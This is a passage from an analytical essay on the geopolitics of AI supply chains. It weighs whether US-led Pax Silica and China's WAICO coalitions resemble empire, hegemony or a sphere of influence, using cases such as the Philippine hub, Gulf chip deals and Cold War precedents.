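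So far Singapore has worked with China without choosing a side. Within a week of signing the San Francisco Declaration, it announced AI governance initiatives with China after its prime minister met Li Qiang in Beijing (Low, 2026, *Singapore unveils green shipping, AI governance initiatives with China*). Membership lists leave out bilateral arrangements like this, so they make the world look more divided than it is.

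The largest group, about 130 of the UN's 193 states, was in neither body. The number falls to roughly 110 if the EU's signature counts for all its members. Some of these states are staying out by choice while they wait for better offers, but some may not have been invited to Pax Silica, and others probably have no official with time to follow the subject.

### A coalition of middle powers

States that dislike both choices could try to organise among themselves. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together, including on AI. Middle powers, such as Canada, South Korea and Brazil, have real influence but cannot set the rules alone.

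Liu (2026) makes a more detailed proposal in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, written for the Bennett School in Cambridge. Liu thinks that no country can build every layer of AI alone, and that attempts to do so waste money and provoke retaliation. Small groups of states should instead combine the parts of the supply chain in which each is strong. If every member needs the others, none can easily bully the rest, and outsiders have to deal with them together.

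The members could pool several things:

- **Bottlenecks.** Some middle powers control steps in chipmaking that are hard to replace. Liu estimates that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon China uses.
- **Demand.** Governments that bought computing power together could ask for lower prices and better terms.
- **Knowledge.** They could share model testing, incident reports and data in languages that large companies neglect.

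Bottlenecks look like the strongest of these assets but would be the hardest to use. American export controls already cover many of these goods, so the United States holds some of the leverage. Japan and South Korea also depend on American troops for their defense, so they would hesitate to threaten the United States.

Liu's own examples show another difficulty. One supply chain for photonic chips, which use light to move data, combines French, Israeli and Swedish companies with an American one, Lumentum, so a great power is already part of the coalition. Middle powers can also use bottlenecks against each other, as Japan did in 2019 when it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which then developed its own suppliers.

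A great power can also break up such a group, and give away less in total, by offering one member better terms to settle alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five states bargain together and a supplier has to give each of them access worth 6, or 30 in total. If the supplier instead offers one member 8 to settle alone, the other four are weaker and accept 3 each, so the supplier gives away only 20. Each member is tempted to take the offer first because it will get only 3 if another member does. The UAE's separate agreement with Washington shows how attractive such terms can be.

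Middle powers want different things. Countries that make chip equipment would like to keep selling to China, while countries with their own AI companies may welcome limits on Chinese competition. The EU wants binding rules, which the Gulf monarchies have little reason to copy. Mineral exporters want high prices, but the manufacturing countries that would be their partners want low ones. Many of the obvious candidates for a third group have also joined a side: India, Japan and South Korea are in Pax Silica, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are in WAICO.

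Both bodies still require little of their members, which leaves room for cooperation on narrower tasks. Shared testing is a good candidate, because a member that left would lose access to the results and a great power would gain little by luring it away. A common reserve of computing power would be more ambitious. If a supplier cut one member off, the others could keep its hospitals and ministries running while it found a replacement, which would make the threat of a cutoff less frightening. For now, though, most of the chips in that reserve would have to come from American companies.

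## Is alliance-building turning into empire-building?

A country that builds its AI on American chips gives the United States some power over it. Some critics think this power is becoming imperial. CEC Philippines' *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026) warns that the Pax Silica coalition could reinforce the Philippines' "subordinate role" as a supplier of resources and industrial sites. But writers use the word "empire" loosely. According to a critique in War on the Rocks, the word becomes meaningless if it covers every powerful state that influences or coerces others.

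### Empire, hegemony, spheres of influence and dependence

The political scientist Michael Doyle defined empire more strictly in *Empires* (1986), as a relationship in which one state "controls the effective political sovereignty" of another society (quoted in Wikisum's *Doyle*). The stronger state decides who governs the weaker one and what rules it lives under. It can gain this control through force, local politicians who collaborate, or economic dependence, even without sending a governor or raising a flag. Anyone who calls a relationship imperial must first show that this control exists.

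A hegemon leads other states and may have a large say in their foreign policy, but they still choose their own rulers and laws. A sphere of influence is a region from which a great power tries to keep its rivals out. Finland was partly in the Soviet Union's sphere during the Cold War. It avoided alliances that Moscow would have resented, but it held free elections and kept a market economy. A country is dependent on another if it would suffer if their relationship ended, even if the other country never uses this to give orders.

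An alliance can turn into an empire. In 478 BC, Greek cities around the Aegean formed a league against Persia and put Athens in command. They joined willingly, and each contributed ships or money. When the island of Naxos tried to leave around 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. A few years later Thasos revolted after a dispute with Athens over markets and a mine, and lost the mine, its fleet and its city walls. Athens later moved the league's treasury to its own city and interfered in members' governments and courts. Sparta also led an alliance and directed its wars. It preferred allies run by a small elite, but mostly left them to manage their own affairs. Doyle therefore treats Athens as an empire and Sparta as a hegemon.

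Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, describe how empires are organised. The centre rules through local intermediaries and makes a separate, unequal bargain with each territory. The territories have few ties with one another, so the empire resembles a wheel with spokes but no rim. If a centre has nine partners, it has nine spokes, and the number of possible ties around the rim is:

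(9 × 8) / 2 = 36

An imperial centre wants as few of those 36 ties as possible, because partners that can compare their terms may resist together. A hegemon has to worry that other states will ally against it, while an empire can usually prevent this by dividing its subjects.

### Four criteria

These definitions suggest four signs that a coalition is becoming an empire:

1. The centre makes different bargains with different partners.
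2. It keeps its partners from combining.
3. It shapes decisions inside their countries.
4. It punishes those that leave.

The first two come from Nexon and Wright, and the third from Doyle. The fourth follows from Doyle's view that an empire must be able to overcome resistance. The third matters most, because a state that decides nothing inside another country isn't ruling it. Different bargains alone are weak evidence of empire, since almost every trading country has them.

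Punishment should also be defined narrowly, as the centre leaving a state worse off than if it had never joined. A club that withdraws its benefits from a departing member hasn't punished it if the member is only back where it started. Dependence makes this distinction harder to draw. A country that closed its own data centres because it trusted a foreign supplier could end up worse off even if the supplier only stopped supplying it.

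According to Wikisum, Doyle also thought control had to last 10 to 20 years to count as an empire, and he likened the difference between brief and lasting control to that "between a stickup and slavery". Pax Silica is one year old and WAICO is younger, so neither could be an empire yet by that standard, though they could still be moving towards one.

### The criteria applied

The table covers the two coalitions, the American chip deals with Gulf states, and the telecoms networks, data centres and surveillance systems that Chinese companies build abroad, often with loans from Chinese state banks.

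| | Pax Silica | American Gulf deals | WAICO | Chinese digital infrastructure abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different bargains | Partly: members sign one text, but projects differ and ten states form an inner group | Yes: the UAE has received easier access to chips than most countries | Little sign: the founders signed one agreement | Yes: Chinese companies and banks negotiate country by country |
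| Partners kept from combining | No: working groups bring members together, though US officials considered barring them from WAICO | Little sign: the deals are separate, but Gulf states can still coordinate | No: members may use it to agree common positions | Partly: secret loan terms make comparison harder |
| Internal decisions shaped | Weakly: members are asked for light regulation, but the EU kept its AI Act; the Philippine hub is disputed | Partly: the UAE agreed to align its security rules with American ones | No known case | Unclear: suppliers gain access and influence, but host governments usually choose the systems |
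| Leaving punished | Untested: US officials drafted a warning, but no member is known to have left | Untested: Washington could withdraw chip approvals | Untested: no member is known to have left | Some retaliation: Ericsson lost business in China after Sweden banned Huawei |

*How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examines 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments in 24 developing countries. Many of the contracts barred borrowers from revealing the terms. A finance minister who can't see what a neighbour paid is less able to negotiate, and Nexon and Wright would expect an imperial centre to keep its partners in that position. But banks also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and the contracts covered many kinds of project besides digital ones.

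The Swedish case is closer to punishment. In October 2020 Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks. The following year the Swedish company Ericsson won about 2 per cent of a large Chinese 5G contract, down from about 11 per cent in an earlier round. China was apparently willing to hurt a company because its home government had rejected a Chinese supplier. But Sweden kept its ban, so China did not control the decision.

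Influence over surveillance systems is harder to judge. A company that installs and maintains a police network may be able to see much of what passes through it. But a ruler who buys a Chinese network to watch opponents is not necessarily taking orders from Beijing. Proving imperial control would require finding decisions that the ruler made unwillingly because China demanded them.

### The Philippine hub

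The Philippines is the most concrete test of whether Pax Silica shapes decisions inside a member country. The coalition's first announced industrial hub is planned for a 4,000-acre zone in New Clark City, on the island of Luzon, and would produce chips, AI inputs and processed minerals for American supply chains. Le (2026) reports in *Trump’s Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* that thousands of students, activists, Indigenous people and others protested with slogans such as "Get off our lands, we are not for sale" in the week before Trump came to Manila in November.

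Some of the complaints concern the Philippine government more than the American one. In Beltran (2026), *Philippines’ Pax Silica AI hub plan slammed for mineral ‘plunder’*, critics accuse the authorities of being insincere with the affected communities. CEC Philippines fears that the hub and the mines and power lines supplying it will displace farmers and Indigenous people, and use up water and electricity. These injustices would not by themselves show that the Philippines is under foreign rule.

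Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, has responded to suggestions that the project could erode Manila's jurisdiction, according to *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* (Seth, 2026). The effect on sovereignty depends on whose courts, police and inspectors have the final say inside the zone, and on whether a later Philippine government could close it. Under a 1903 treaty, the United States ran the Panama Canal Zone as if it were the sovereign, with its own courts and police, until 1979. An industrial estate under Philippine law would be nothing like that, even if every tenant were American.

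The Philippine government also wants the hub for its own reasons. It estimates that the hub could attract up to $70 billion and create up to 200,000 jobs, and officials hope it will move the country beyond the lower-value end of chipmaking. CEC Philippines counters that foreign companies and politically connected Filipinos would capture much of the value, with the Marcos administration's help. If so, the arrangement would partly resemble an empire that rules through local elites. But it would be imperial rule only if those elites were carrying out American decisions, and a government that invites foreign investors on bad terms may simply have made a bad decision.

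### The case that a shift is under way

The best evidence for a shift is that Washington has considered changing Pax Silica's terms after partners signed. According to a commentary in Caixin Global, the Trump administration assured Singapore in May 2026 that membership did not require it to choose between the United States and China, but by August Singapore had received a letter telling it to choose. Other reports describe only a draft that officials had not sent by November, so the commentary may be wrong that Singapore received the letter. But if the assurance is accurate, the draft shows that some officials wanted to turn a coalition that states could join freely into one that restricted their other relationships.

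The White House set out a broader version of this idea in its National Security Strategy of late 2025. The strategy calls for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to lead the world. In the Western Hemisphere it goes further and proposes a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 warning that European powers should stay out of the Americas. The United States would stop outside rivals from owning or controlling vital assets there, and would make aid and the terms of alliances depend on whether countries reduced rivals' influence over ports and other important infrastructure. It would also seek no-bid contracts for American companies, especially from the countries that depend most on the United States.

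Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama have joined Pax Silica, so this policy could apply to its members. If Washington threatened to withhold chips until Chile cancelled a Chinese contract, and Chile gave in, the United States would be shaping a decision inside a partner country. But the White House also says it respects national sovereignty and is reluctant to intervene abroad. A strategy shows only what a government intends or wants others to believe. The plan for the Americas looks more like a sphere of influence than an empire, because its main purpose is to keep rivals out.

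Trump's claims to Greenland raise a more direct question of control. In *Further Back to the Future*, Goddard and Newman (2025) argue that the claims make little sense as ordinary security policy, since the United States already has a base there and Denmark has repeatedly offered to let it expand its presence. An essay in Tech Policy Press, which Le links to, treats the pursuit of Greenland and Pax Silica as parts of the same "imperial AI ambitions". There is some support for that connection, because Greenland has large, mostly undeveloped deposits of rare earths, which the AI supply chain needs.

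If the United States took control of Greenland against its people's wishes, that would be empire-building by almost any definition, but not through AI cooperation. The threat makes such cooperation harder, because governments that see the United States question an ally's borders have more reason to avoid depending on American chips. Even so, the EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026.

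### Neo-royalism

Stacie Goddard and Abraham Newman think the order Trump is promoting is better described as "neo-royalism" than as traditional rivalry between sovereign states. In a neo-royalist international order, small cliques around a ruler are in charge. They include relatives, loyal officials and wealthy business people, and they use states' military and economic power to gain money and status for themselves.

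Goddard and Newman contrast neo-royalism with two other kinds of order. In the traditional order, states recognise each other as legal equals and build up national power. In the liberal order that followed, states also accept common rules in the hope of peace and prosperity. Under neo-royalism, the ruler recognises only a few other rulers as equals, and everyone else has to seek favour by offering tribute, which can be money, gifts or praise. Arbitrary threats help the ruler by increasing demand for protection against them.

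Their example from the chip trade is Nvidia's agreement to share revenue from its Chinese sales with the US government. They describe companies as "tithing" for exceptions to government policy, and they think such deals make important businesses more dependent on the president. They also cite the aircraft that Qatar's royal family gave Trump and a $1.5 billion Trump Organization development in Vietnam, although they do not connect either to AI.

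Newman (2025), in *Global Governance in Times of International Order Transformation*, links the theory to his earlier work on chokepoints with the phrase "Weaponized Interdependence for Parochial Concerns". A government normally uses a chokepoint to hurt an enemy or protect national security. In a neo-royalist order, the ruler could use it to help friends or make others pay. A decision on a chip licence, for example, would depend more on who applied than on where the chips were going.

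One way to tell the theories apart is to look at which partners get better terms. If the United States is acting as a hegemon, these should be the partners that contribute something useful or protect American technology. If neo-royalism is right, personal closeness to the president should matter more, even when the deal harms the United States. The official reasons for easing controls on the UAE, its military support and its protection of American technology, fit hegemony better. But a government would probably give such reasons in either case.

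Nvidia's payment shows that the US government will sell exceptions to its own security policy, but it doesn't show that members of an AI coalition have to pay tribute. Nvidia is an American company, not a foreign partner, and the money goes to the government rather than to the president's family.

Pax Silica also has features that neo-royalism does not explain well. State Department officials run it, its inner group has agreed on definitions of sensitive technology, and it plans permanent working groups. None of this would be necessary if access depended only on personal favours. Goddard and Newman published their essay three weeks before the coalition's launch, and they describe neo-royalism as one possible order among several, not as a prediction. They also expect trouble when rulers leave office, because successors bring different circles. If Pax Silica's terms stayed much the same under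 the next president, that would count against the theory.

Tribute also differs from empire in Doyle's sense, because a government may flatter or pay a dangerous neighbour so that it can keep making its own decisions. Neo-royalism is therefore more useful for asking who benefits from a bargain than for establishing who rules.

### The case against

Pax Silica has few of the means of control that an empire would need. Its main texts are not binding, the EU joined without giving up its AI Act, and Washington is not known to have punished Kazakhstan or Singapore for also working with China.

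Some of the evidence against empire-building is stronger than the rest. Voluntary entry proves little, because the allies of Athens also joined voluntarily and later became its subjects. The agreements' weak terms prove somewhat more, but a powerful state can make demands that no treaty contains. The best evidence is that Washington has not punished partners for hedging, since this concerns what it has done. Even so, American officials may only be waiting to do so until partners depend on the United States more.

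Liu argues that AI production is "not an empire that can be conquered by a single superpower" because no country can build every layer of AI alone. This is a good argument against complete self-reliance, but a state doesn't have to produce everything to control others. Britain's nineteenth-century empire depended on imported cotton and food. Liu's own examples show how control can extend across a dispersed system. American law can require American companies to hand over data stored abroad, and the United States has restricted China's access to chip-design software. Control therefore depends on whether partners can use their own parts of the supply chain to resist. The Netherlands can use access to ASML's machines as leverage, while a country that only rents computing power has much less to withhold.

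Yuanyuan Fang and Shenghao Zhang argue that technological leadership depends on how other states align with a leader, resist it or adapt its model (discussed in Zhang, Hu and Galligan, *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0*, 2025). A country can have the best technology and still fail to lead if others use it on their own terms. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, likewise expects states to manage their dependence separately for minerals, hardware and legal rules instead of choosing one side.

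AI models are particularly hard to control because no one can recall released weights. The Caixin Global commentary argues that a ban on Chinese models would damage Singapore's economy and still fail. An empire based on AI would therefore have to rely mainly on chips, cloud services and network equipment.

### Was earlier American leadership less coercive?

Judging whether American leadership is turning into empire requires an accurate picture of what it was before. The United States often coerced its allies over technology during the Cold War. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end American aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, although presidents could and did make exceptions. In 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, but he gave up after about five months of European protests.

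Chips also caused conflict. In 1987 the United States accused Japan of breaking a semiconductor agreement and responded with 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese electronics. The San Francisco Declaration is mild compared with those tariffs, which the United States imposed on one of its closest allies, a country where it had troops stationed.

But American allies could usually refuse or leave. France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and told American forces to leave, which they did. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept American forces at Subic Bay, and the last of them left in 1992. The Soviet Union, by contrast, invaded Hungary in 1956 after the Hungarian government announced it would leave the Warsaw Pact. The historian Geir Lundestad described the American role in Western Europe after the Second World War as an "empire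 by invitation", because European governments had asked for American money and protection. Under Doyle's definition, most of that relationship was hegemony.

The United States did control other countries' politics more directly elsewhere. In 1954, for example, the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president. Goddard and Newman acknowledge that, under the older orders, states often failed to respect each other's legal equality. When they contrast the liberal order with neo-royalism, they are therefore partly comparing an ideal with what the Trump administration actually does.

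Washington now offers its partners less in return for their cooperation. This is a better reason to worry that the United States is moving from hegemony to empire than its coercion over chips, which is not new and so can't show such a shift by itself. During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend its main allies and accepted many common trade rules. Pax Silica contains no promise of defence and only a vague commitment to provide technology. These terms make American leadership less generous, but they also give partners less reason to obey.

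### Companies and regulators as empires

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao applies the word "empire" to companies instead of states, comparing OpenAI and similar firms to colonial powers. She argues that they take people's data without consent, rely on badly paid workers in poorer countries, use up local land and water, and justify all this with a promise to benefit humanity. The comparison draws attention to people whom diplomats rarely mention, including the workers who label disturbing material.

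Hao's argument is mainly about companies' power over workers, creators and communities. A company can be an empire in Doyle's sense, as the East India Company was when it collected taxes and ran an army in India, but OpenAI does neither. Even if she is entirely right about exploitation, the United States might still be a hegemon rather than an empire in its dealings with other states.

*Digital Empires* (2023), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, describes an American model of technology regulation based on markets, a Chinese one based on the state and a European one based on rights. Each power spreads its model abroad. The EU often does this through what Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect", in which companies apply European rules elsewhere to avoid making different products for different markets.

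This regulatory influence is an empire only in a figurative sense, because foreign governments can usually pass different laws. It has also been weak in AI so far. Chatham House finds that many governments that might have copied the EU have instead avoided strict rules, worked through their own regions or turned to the United States and China. It thinks the EU lacks influence partly because the EU has few leading AI companies and little chip manufacturing.

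### What would count as a clear case

Terms vary noticeably from deal to deal, especially in the Gulf and in Chinese projects. So far, this shows only that the great powers negotiate with each country separately. The differences would look more imperial if two countries offered the same goods and protected technology equally well, but one received worse terms because its government refused political instructions.

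Pax Silica's working groups currently build ties between partners. If the United States ordered those partners not to compare contracts, buy computing power together or negotiate as a group, it would clearly be trying to divide them. The Netherlands and Japan would be a revealing case because both make equipment that chip factories need. If they agreed on a common policy for selling it and Washington threatened one of them until it withdrew, the coalition would start to look like a set of countries tied to Washington but not to each other.

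There is evidence of pressure on governments' internal decisions, but not of control over them. The UAE agreed to security conditions for chips that it wanted, and Britain could refuse to change its food standards when the United States suspended their technology deal. Evidence of control would be much clearer if a government repealed an AI law, dismissed a minister or gave up its courts' authority over an industrial zone because a supplier had threatened to cut it off. A single concession of this kind would still be coercion rather than empire, because Doyle's definition of empire requires the supplier to get its way repeatedly, over many years and on matters that the government would otherwise decide for itself.

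Nobody can yet say whether either coalition would punish a member for leaving. If Kazakhstan left Pax Silica and was only no longer invited to meetings, it would just be losing a benefit of membership. It would be punishment if Washington also blocked chips that Kazakhstan was buying before it joined, or imposed tariffs on its uranium. The same test would apply to China if a country left WAICO and Chinese companies then stopped maintaining its telephone network.
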